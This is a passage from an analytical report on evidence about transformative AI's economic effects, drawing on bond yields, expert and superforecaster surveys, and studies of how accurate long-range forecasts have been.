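But nobody is sure, and this uncertainty greatly weakens the signal. The table uses the same values of $\rho$ and $\sigma$ and averages the bond's value to investors over the possible futures.

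| What investors expect over the next 30 years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| Growth of 1% throughout | 2.00% |
| A 10% chance that growth jumps to 30% after year 20 | 2.33% |
| A 10% chance of extinction before the bond repays | 2.35% |
| A 50% chance that growth jumps to 30% after year 20 | 4.13% |
| Certainty that growth jumps to 30% after year 20 | 11.67% |

Extra money matters more to a bond's owner in a future without an AI boom, so those futures mostly determine the bond's price. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not nearly certain of explosive growth, but weak evidence against their giving it a 10% chance.

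When Chow and colleagues first posted the argument in January 2023, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong. The table suggests that investors might also have considered transformative AI possible but unlikely. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab earlier rated the 10-year real rate as neutral, but by July 2026 it counted as mild evidence for transformative AI. Heavier government borrowing could also raise rates, so AI need not be the cause.

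The link between growth and interest rates has some support. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries, and found that real rates tend to be higher where and when people expect faster growth. But these forecasts concerned ordinary growth of a few per cent, so applying the result to 30% growth is a long extrapolation.

The kind of growth AI brings may also matter. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept that interest rates might not rise if new products kept extra money as useful as before, or if people cared only about being richer than others. Trammell's argument that people will keep inventing things to buy, which counted against a high labour share, therefore also weakens the argument from interest rates.

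The most important exception for human work arises when the gains from AI go mostly to people who don't live on wages. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The Ramsey rule helps explain this fall. If the people who buy safe bonds live mainly on wages and expect their consumption to shrink by 1% a year, $r$ is 1% minus 1%, or zero. Low rates could therefore mean that investors expect little from AI, or that many savers fear for their jobs.

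### Bond yields around new AI models

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at how bond yields change around AI news. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell. The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI*, found average falls of more than 0.12 points around releases in 2023 and 2024.

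To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the release dates with 5,000 sets of dates drawn at random from the same years. Within 15 trading days on either side of a release, falls at least as extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for testing many bonds. Within 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard.

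They also used the forecasting site Metaculus to judge whether each release was good or bad news about the speed of AI progress. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group. This makes coincidence less likely, though 16 of the 30 dates were in 2025, so many windows overlap. Dropping any single date leaves the pattern much the same, but dropping certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

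The direction is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule suggests for good news about AI. Taken literally, a standard model implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or made extreme outcomes such as extinction or unlimited abundance less likely. Over 30 releases, the reduction in expected growth would total about 1.5 points, most of a rich country's normal growth. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large and discuss other explanations.

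One is Maresca's, in which AI enriches shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds grow poorer. Another comes from the economist Ricardo Caballero, who suggests that AI mainly enriches households that save much of their wealth, and that their extra savings push interest rates down. Bondholders would then be buying bonds to invest their gains rather than to prepare for lost wages.

A third explanation is that faster growth makes government debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises public spending, and calculates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US debt by $1.3 trillion. If so, greater optimism about growth would lead investors to accept lower yields. The price of insurance against a US default should then also have fallen, but Andrews and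 Farboodi found no strong pattern in it.

They also cite Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. That would fit the idea that investors care how widely the gains from AI spread. None of the explanations clearly accounts for why yields did not rise after disappointing releases. Those releases may still have been mildly good news about what AI would eventually be able to do.

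The results are better evidence that investors pay attention to AI than of what they expect it to do. The same fall in yields could reflect doubts about growth, fear of lost wages or confidence in public finances, and each would mean something different for human work.

### What bond prices leave out

The longest standard US government bond runs for 30 years, so one issued today matures in 2056. Some governments have issued longer bonds, and Chow and colleagues considered real rates up to 50 years ahead, but no liquid market covers a full century. Growth forecasts that extend further than these markets have no market price to support them, only the record of earlier 25- and 50-year forecasts.

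Market prices also provide little information about whether humans or machines hold authority. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year in two countries, one run by a human parliament and the other by machines. If both are equally sure to repay their debts, the Ramsey rule gives them the same interest rate. A loss of human authority would affect bond prices only if it changed people's consumption, their chance of survival or the safety of repayment. Even then, it could be hard to tell whether investors feared extinction or expected unlimited abundance, since both would make a bond worthless to its owner and affect its price in the same way.

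A merger of humans and machines might affect interest rates through $\rho$. People who expected to live for centuries as uploads would have more reason to save, which would push rates down. But an ageing population or fear of a recession could equally lower rates, and bond prices alone can't be used to tell which cause is responsible.

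## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Unlike bond prices, surveys of people's forecasts can cover any date and any subject. But respondents usually lose nothing by being wrong, and their answers can depend heavily on the wording of the question.

### The same event, 69 years apart

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues answered the largest survey of its kind up to then. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in 2025 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. They told both groups to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service. The forecast dates therefore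 don't account for work in which being human is itself an advantage, and such work may keep automation from ever being complete.

The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gave machines an even chance, with results from two earlier surveys.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

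The dates are now mostly of historical interest, because the respondents had not seen any of the AI systems of the past three years. The gap between the date for tasks and the date for occupations matters more. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In all three surveys, it was more than 60 years later.

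Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the 69-year gap. It may be a *framing effect*, a change in people's answers caused by a change in wording that should not matter. Respondents may also think there is more to an occupation than its tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this could explain such a large gap only if respondents thought disruption very likely.

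Question order seems a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a difficult case in mind, while people asked about "every task" may have pictured typical ones. If so, the later date may reflect either more careful thought or too much weight on one vivid example.

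Another framing effect appeared within the question about tasks. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for the year when machines would reach each one, and their combined forecast put a 50% chance 17 years away. The other half were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, and their forecast put a 50% chance 34 years away. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment with a larger effect, in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed almost a millionfold between two versions of a question, one of which included examples of very unlikely events.

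A larger sample would not solve this problem, because averaging removes individual errors but not a shared reaction to the wording. Who responds can also affect the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, although the team found no sign that the low response rate greatly affected the results.

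### What economists expect by 2050

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked far fewer people for much more detail. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 *superforecasters* (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid respondents.

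Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 45% | 41% |
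| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive taxis anywhere people can drive | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days; help in any home or factory | 14% | 13% | 18% |

AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 62%, almost the same as economists did. Software may reach the moderate level well before 2030, since leading models can already finish some week-long tasks.

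Respondents then forecast the US economy, both overall and under each scenario. The next table gives economists' median forecasts for 2050. The bracketed ranges run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th, so economists typically gave an 80% chance that the result would fall inside them.

| Measure | Recent value | 2050 overall | 2050 after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 58.3% (50–65%) | 55% (45.5–61%) |
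| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% (0.4–5%) | 3.5% (1–7%) |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Labour share, businesses outside farming | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |

The standard deviation of the economists' combined wealth forecasts was 6.4 percentage points overall and 7.6 after rapid progress. Economists also expected participation to fall to 59.2% after slow progress, mostly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues therefore attribute just over half of the decline in the rapid scenario, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

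With rapid AI progress, AI experts expected higher growth, at 5.3% a year, and a labour share of only 40%. Still, no group's median came close to the 30% growth that some economists think possible. Economists said they were cautious because electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and because of ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues add that the survey's prominent display of historical data may have drawn forecasts towards past values.

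### Where economists disagree

Two economists with different forecasts for 2050 may disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tried to separate these with a standard result about variance. If $Y$ is an outcome such as participation and $S$ is the scenario, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid S)]}_{\text{within scenarios}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid S])}_{\text{between scenarios}}.$$

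The variance within scenarios would remain even if everyone knew which scenario would happen, while the variance between scenarios comes from not knowing which one will. The researchers then divided each variance into the uncertainty of individual economists and the disagreement among them, combining the slow and moderate scenarios for this purpose. The table shows the shares for 2050.

| Source of variance | Participation | Growth | Wealth |
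|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 57% | 75% | 79% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 40% | 19% | 19% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.5% | 5% | 2% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The forecasts show why the last row is so small. A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Forecast participation in 2050 is 4.2 points lower after rapid progress than after slow progress, so moving from 6.7% to 20% changes the expected figure by only about half a point. By contrast, the middle half of economists' forecasts for participation after rapid progress ran from 50% to 60%.

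Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of capable AI, not about how fast it will arrive. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that the disagreement was about AI, not economics.

The conclusion is less secure for 2050 than for 2030, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 could still expect very different AI in 2045, and the calculation would treat the resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. This may help explain why disagreement within scenarios accounts for 12% of the variance in participation forecasts for 2030 but 40% for 2050. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have imagined different levels of AI within the same scenario, though they think this had a limited effect. A survey that specified what AI could do in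 2045 would separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about economics much better.

### Is 55% participation consistent with rapid progress?

In the rapid scenario, AI would become better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks around 2030. Yet economists expected that in 2050, 55% of adults would still be working or looking for work, and 6% of those would be unemployed. These forecasts imply that about 52% of adults would have jobs, compared with about 60% today.

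There is no outright contradiction, because the scenario stops short of full automation and many people might work on the few tasks that only people can do. Respondents were also told that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay the use of AI. Customers may insist on dealing with people, and economists expected care and service industries to employ 57% of the labour force, up from 46%. Participation could stay high even if wages collapsed, because people with no other income would still need to work.

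However, the economists did not expect wages to collapse. They expected the median household's real income to rise from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. Their other forecasts suggest that they imagined a limited role for AI. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI surpasses all paralegals, clerical workers and customer service agents by 2030, yet the economists expected the industries that employ most office workers to still have about 20% of the labour force in 2050. They also expected people to use generative AI in only 62% of working hours.

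Slow adoption could reconcile these figures with the scenario. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric power. But AI would presumably keep improving after 2030, especially if it could do years of research in days, and it could help firms with adoption. Adoption would have to stay slow for 20 years while its benefits kept growing. That could happen if laws or customers reserved much of the work for people, but it is a strong assumption.

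Karger and colleagues report that economists who departed from the scenario in their written explanations usually assumed faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. The 55% figure is therefore probably best read as a forecast for a world with excellent software and mediocre robots. It is weak evidence about what would happen if robots could work in any home or factory.

Some forecasts were much lower than the median. The economists' combined probabilities gave about a 14% chance that participation would be below 45% after rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), which helped run the study, published a summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which notes that some economists mentioned a "post-work economy" as a possibility.

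### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same institute runs a monthly survey called LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people who work in AI companies, superforecasters and members of the public. It answers some questions more than once so researchers can see how views change.

In February 2026 the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey by Karger and colleagues. The panel's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, twice the median in the original sample. Differences between the two groups of economists may explain part of this gap, but LEAP also collected its answers later on average. The two samples had similar expectations about the economy. However, LEAP's median computer scientist forecast 50% participation in 2050 after rapid progress, and a quarter of the computer scientists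 expected 30% or less.

In April and May the panel considered AGI, defined as an AI system that people can buy and that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as a person. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

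Full automation also includes physical work, at no more than human cost, so the same experts' dates for it should be later. But Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that both AI experts and superforecasters have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress.

The panel has also raised its expectations of AI's impact. In the same survey, experts gave an average 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, 24% that it would be comparable to that of agriculture, and 11% that it would be comparable to that of the rise of humans. Over nine months, the experts' average rating on this ten-point scale had risen by 0.2 points and the superforecasters' by 0.4.

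In June and July 2026, the median expert on the panel expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 after rapid AI progress and 85 after slow progress, compared with 79 now (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). In the same survey, the forecast for growth in advanced economies in 2050 was 5% after rapid progress, with a one in ten chance of at least 10%.

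Forecasts of catastrophe cover similar periods. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute cites expert estimates of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Spread evenly over 78 years, the survey's two estimates are hazard rates of about 0.005% and 0.04% a year.

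Answers to questions about capability, health and survival give little evidence about whether humans will still govern in 2100 or whether people will have merged with machines. Grace and colleagues came closest when they asked how concerned people should be, over the next 30 years, about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals reducing humans' role in making decisions. More than 30% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. But people may worry about an outcome because they think it is likely or because it would be terrible, so these answers can't be converted into a probability.

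### Questions nobody will live to see answered

Nobody who makes a forecast for 2126, or who must decide now whether to trust one, will learn whether it was right. Researchers have several ways to get more careful answers to questions about the distant future, but each has a weakness.

*Conditional forecasts* let experts on AI estimate the chance of rapid progress and economists estimate its effects. But only one of the conditions comes true, so if AI progress is slow, nobody will find out whether 55% was a good forecast for the rapid scenario.

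A conditional forecast also does not necessarily describe cause and effect. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) gives the example of a bad economy that helps the Democrats win an election and then continues. A forecaster can correctly expect a bad economy if they win, even though their victory does not cause it. Similarly, rapid AI progress might be more likely during an arms race, and the arms race would itself change growth and employment.

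One remedy is to hold other circumstances fixed by including them in the condition. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but feasible for AI forecasters. Alexander reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that in a test about a year earlier AI did significantly worse on conditional ones. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying causal forecasts in the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on. This is a good way to measure causal forecasting skill, although a society's rules, unlike a game's, may change within a century.

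Researchers can also ask people to forecast what other experts will say. LEAP's question about AGI, for example, depends on whether most panel members agree that AGI exists, which gives a vague concept a definite test. Because that test lies in the future, another version asks forecasters to predict what a separate group of experts is saying today, so that organisers can reward accuracy immediately. However, forecasters then gain by predicting a mistake that many experts make, and someone who knows better has a reason not to say so.

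Such questions are easy to misread. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that 70% of experts will call it moderate and 30% rapid. The forecaster's expected share of votes for "rapid" is 30%, but they see no chance that most experts will choose it. LEAP's first report presented such expected shares as probabilities. According to comments on the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised both the report and the post after readers objected.

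A *short-term proxy question* resolves within a few years, and its answer should change the long-run forecast. For example, the median LEAP expert expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. The answer will show which group understood the pace of AI better, but its value for longer forecasts depends on how closely the short-term and long-run questions are linked.

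Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of a labour share below 20% in 2075 if AI passes some test by 2030, and a 15% chance if it does not. If the forecaster also gives AI a 30% chance of passing, the forecast today is $0.3 \times 0.40 + 0.7 \times 0.15$, or 22.5%. In 2030 it should move to 40% or 15%. If the two conditional figures were 23% and 22%, the test would be almost useless as a proxy, no matter how accurately people predicted its result.

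The groups that Karger and colleagues surveyed all had overall median forecasts between 2.4% and 2.5% for growth in 2030, so actual growth that year cannot show which group to trust about 2050. It may be more useful for comparing individuals, since a quarter of economists expected 2% or less and a quarter expected 3% or more.

*Consistency checks* can be run before outcomes are known. A person's scenario probabilities must add up to 100%, and their overall expected value must equal the average of their expected values for each scenario, weighted by those probabilities. Karger and colleagues contacted respondents whose answers failed such checks and let them revise. The economists' medians for participation in 2050 were 59.2%, 57% and 55% in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Weighted by the average probability given to each scenario, these medians average 57.6%, close to the economists'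 overall forecast of 58.3%. The rule strictly applies to averages rather than medians, so a small difference is not a mistake.

The same method can connect questions that surveys usually ask separately. Humans cannot hold authority if they are extinct, so anyone who gives extinction by 2100 a 3% chance must give at least 3% to the end of human authority by then. Likewise, the chance that machines can do every occupation by some date should be at least as high as the chance that they can do every task. The combined forecasts in all three surveys of AI researchers failed that check. Passing such checks does not prove skill, however, because someone who is certain that participation will be 62% in every scenario would also pass.

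## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Consistency checks can expose a bad forecast early, but forecasters can demonstrate skill only by being right about real events. There is little such evidence for forecasts that look more than ten years ahead. The longest test of expert judgement covers 25 years. Economists have tested statistical models over 50 years, but nobody has run a comparable test over a century.

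### Nuclear weapons and borders, 1988 to 2022

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people who studied world politics for forecasts. By 2022, every forecast that looked 25 years ahead or less had reached its end date. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports how accurate those forecasts were.

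Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of 40 possible changes to national borders over the same periods. Tetlock wanted subjects that change slowly, because nobody could name the US president 25 years ahead. He also avoided very easy questions, such as whether Iceland would build a bomb. Within 25 years, the event had happened for 5 of the two groups' 42 nuclear questions (12%) and 9 of the 40 border questions (23%).

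The researchers graded each forecast with the *Brier score*, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome:

$$B = (f - x)^2$$

Here $f$ is the stated probability, and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues to their critics, reports that specialists gave Pakistan an average 71% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998, so that forecast scores $(0.71 - 1)^2$, or 0.08. If Pakistan had never tested, the forecast would have scored 0.50.

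The table shows average scores. The base-rate rows show what someone would have scored by giving every case the same probability, equal to how often the event happened. This comparison is demanding because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known those rates.

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status, generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
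| Nuclear status, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Over 25 years, nuclear specialists' forecasts of which countries would go nuclear had half the error of predicting the base rate. On average, specialists gave a 72% chance to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists' warnings were also more reliable, since 23% of their forecasts above 50% were wrong, compared with 45% for generalists. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting borders, where error grew by 0.005 a year, compared with 0.002 for nuclear status.

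Another measure shows the same difference: how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Nuclear specialists did so about 98% of the time in their 5-year forecasts and 97% in their 25-year forecasts. For borders, the figure fell from 86% to 75%.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the study. The samples were tiny, with four nuclear specialists in 1988. Participants classified themselves as specialists and spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so they had to round a 3% risk down to zero. Zero made up 65% of all answers. The researchers also accept that the predictability they found comes from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

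The nuclear result also depends on three countries and a single run of history. The specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming a nuclear power, and it came close to building a bomb. Counting it as a nuclear power would slightly increase the specialists' advantage. In 1997, specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and generalists put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because no war happened. If one had, they would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 to the generalists' 0.73. The same problem affects anyone who gives a low probability to humans losing authority, because decades of good scores would be consistent with both a tiny risk and a moderate one.

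### What the critics said

Poast, one of three political scientists who published responses, questions in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* whether a yes-or-no forecast is the right thing to score. In 1990 John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale violence if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, so events never tested the forecast, but a scorer who ignored the condition would mark it wrong. Most forecasts about human work after full automation are also conditional, so a long record of unconditional forecasts would be little help in judging their accuracy.

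Daniel Treisman argued that expertise helps when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. A bomb requires particular materials and equipment, which specialists can watch a country acquire. Borders change in too many ways for knowledge of one case to help much with another. Etel Solingen suggested that generalists relied too heavily on the theory that a threatened country will arm itself if it can. The averages in Tetlock and colleagues' reply fit Solingen's explanation fairly well. Generalists gave Saudi Arabia a 14% chance and Taiwan 7%, while specialists gave them 6% and 1%.

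### From borders to human roles

Treisman's distinction probably applies to forecasts about people and machines too. Whether a robot can replace a warehouse worker depends on a few things an engineer can check, such as grip, speed and cost. But a scandal, a war or a single court case could determine whether a parliament lets an AI system make binding decisions. Specialist knowledge should therefore help more in forecasting what machines can do than what societies will permit.

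The border study is most relevant to changes that countries make separately. One example is whether each of the UN's 193 members will let an AI system own property by 2051. This resembles Tetlock's questions because there are many cases, change is probably rare, and countries can act independently of their neighbours. Forecasters could make a prediction for each country now and learn a good deal from the first five years of results.

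Full automation differs from border changes because the same technology would reach most countries within a few years. Forty national labour shares would then be more like a single case than like 40 borders, so there would be no equivalent of the 23% base rate. AI capabilities have also grown fast, whereas the pressure on borders did not grow steadily between 1997 and 2022.

People tend to underestimate how even a constant risk accumulates. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance of happening within five years should, if the risk stays the same, give it a 36% chance within ten years and 67% within 25. Most participants whose first forecast was 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than a constant risk implies. The same habit would cause a much larger error in forecasting the end of an arrangement if the risk of its ending were rising.

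Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores and extended them to longer horizons. In these projections, border forecasts become no better than always saying 50% at just over 50 years, while nuclear specialists still do better than that at a century. The curves are fitted to only three horizons, so they are weak evidence. But if borders kept changing at the same rate, about 40% of the 40 cases would change within 50 years. Forecasting 40% for every case would then score 0.24, so the experts' judgement would add nothing to a count of past changes.

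### Why older forecasts teach so little

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, searched for collections of past forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that it was hard to learn much from them. Such forecasts might otherwise have substituted for a new 25-year study, since people were predicting the distant future long before Tetlock began scoring their predictions.

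Many long-range forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. The chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 might qualify, or perhaps nothing did until language models arrived. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is much easier to judge, and was only slightly too high. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that researchers later found disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

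Few of the old forecasters stated probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each, but very overconfident if they were 90% sure. The forecasts also seldom came with a benchmark, such as a simple extension of the existing trend, to show whether the questions were hard. Most studies had no plan to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to try to be accurate.

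Muehlhauser also identifies two problems that would remain even with a good set of scores. Without an experiment that assigns people to different methods, researchers cannot tell why some forecasters did better. Success with one type of question also may not carry over to another. Muehlhauser paid for a new study of old forecasts but thought its results were too weak to support major conclusions.

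The evidence for still longer periods is mostly anecdotal, so people can always find examples to defend or attack long-range forecasting. Tarsney notes in *Can we predictably improve the far future?* that it is very hard to find accurate, non-trivial predictions made more than a century ahead, and fairly easy to find failures. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that such forecasting is impossible, since hardly anyone has written down century-long forecasts with probabilities.

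### Simple models over 25 and 50 years

Economists can create a track record without waiting by giving a model only the data available at some past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, did this for ten variables, including growth, inflation and interest rates, each in 7 to 18 countries. Most of the series run from the 1870s to 2020. They started with 48 years of data, forecast each variable's average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated the process.

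Each forecast was a range that should contain the true figure 68% of the time. The table shows how often the ranges from two of the six models did so. In one model, a variable drifts back towards its usual level, which suits growth and inflation. In the other, a *random walk*, each year's change starts from the variable's current level, which suits interest rates. Brackets show the middle half of the results.

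| Years ahead | Variables that return to a usual level | Variables that wander |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% (61–80%) | 70% (58–77%) |
| 25 | 66% (53–78%) | 72% (39–84%) |
| 50 | 54% (28–80%) | 78% (44–89%) |

Lunsford and West conclude that simple models can be reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years but that none is at 50. Results at 50 years are typically not terrible, but they vary so much between series that someone forecasting a single country's growth could not rely on them. There is also little data for testing. A 150-year series contains at most ten separate 10-year test periods, four 25-year periods and two 50-year periods, and for many countries one of those two includes the Second World War.

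Good calibration at 25 years does not mean these models can predict full automation. Suppose the labour share starts at 60% and follows a random walk, moving by about one percentage point in a typical year. After $T$ years, the typical distance from the start is $\sqrt{T}$ points, which is 5 points after 25 years and 7 points after 49. To fall below 20% by 2075, the share would have to move almost six times the typical distance, and the model would give this a chance of less than one in a million. But all the data come from years when the economy needed human workers. The model's forecast is therefore useful mainly for the part of a conditional forecast that assumes full automation does not arrive.

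### How fast evidence loses weight

A forecast can gradually lose influence compared with what a person would have believed without it, rather than becoming worthless on a particular date. In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, the economist David Rhys Bernard tried to measure how quickly this happens.

Bernard used eight trials of programmes in poorer countries, such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, that followed people for 5 to 20 years. Bernard used a statistical method to predict each programme's later effects from its early ones, then compared the predictions with the actual results. The preferred estimate compares predictions of the same outcome, to avoid confusing distant questions with hard ones. For example, it compares two predictions of deworming's effect on income after ten years, one using two years of data and the other using six. The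 squared error grew by about 0.0009 for each additional year ahead, measured in units that make different outcomes comparable.

If errors keep growing at a steady rate, the weight a forecast deserves after $t$ years is

$$w(t) = \frac{V}{V + kt},$$

where $k$ is the yearly growth in squared error and $V$, which is 0.054, measures how much the true effects vary between programmes. The remaining weight goes to the person's earlier belief. Suppose that someone expects a programme to have no effect, and a forecast then puts its effect at 100 units a year. With a weight of 10%, they should now expect 10 units. On the preferred estimate, weight falls to 10% after 561 years and 1% after 6,168.

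Those dates are very sensitive to assumptions about error growth. The growth in error is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and twenty years of data cannot show whether it would later speed up or slow down. Rethink Priorities reports that weight could reach 10% after as little as 68 years if error growth accelerates, or only after 13,276 years if it slows. The report is also inconsistent about its preferred case, giving 1,600 years in the introduction but 561 in the summary and results.

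The same formulas give the weights at shorter horizons. The "fast" column uses the highest rate of steady growth that Bernard considered.

| Years ahead | Preferred estimate | Fast, steady growth in error | Accelerating growth | Slowing growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 48% | 66% | 93% |
| 25 | 71% | 27% | 33% | 88% |
| 50 | 55% | 16% | 15% | 82% |
| 100 | 38% | 9% | 6% | 74% |

Even at 50 years, only two and a half times the longest follow-up, the weight ranges from 15% to 82%, so the figure of 561 years is best read as an illustration of the method. Bernard also assumes that, before seeing a forecast, people are equally uncertain about every date. If they are more uncertain about the distant future, the weight given to a forecast falls more slowly.

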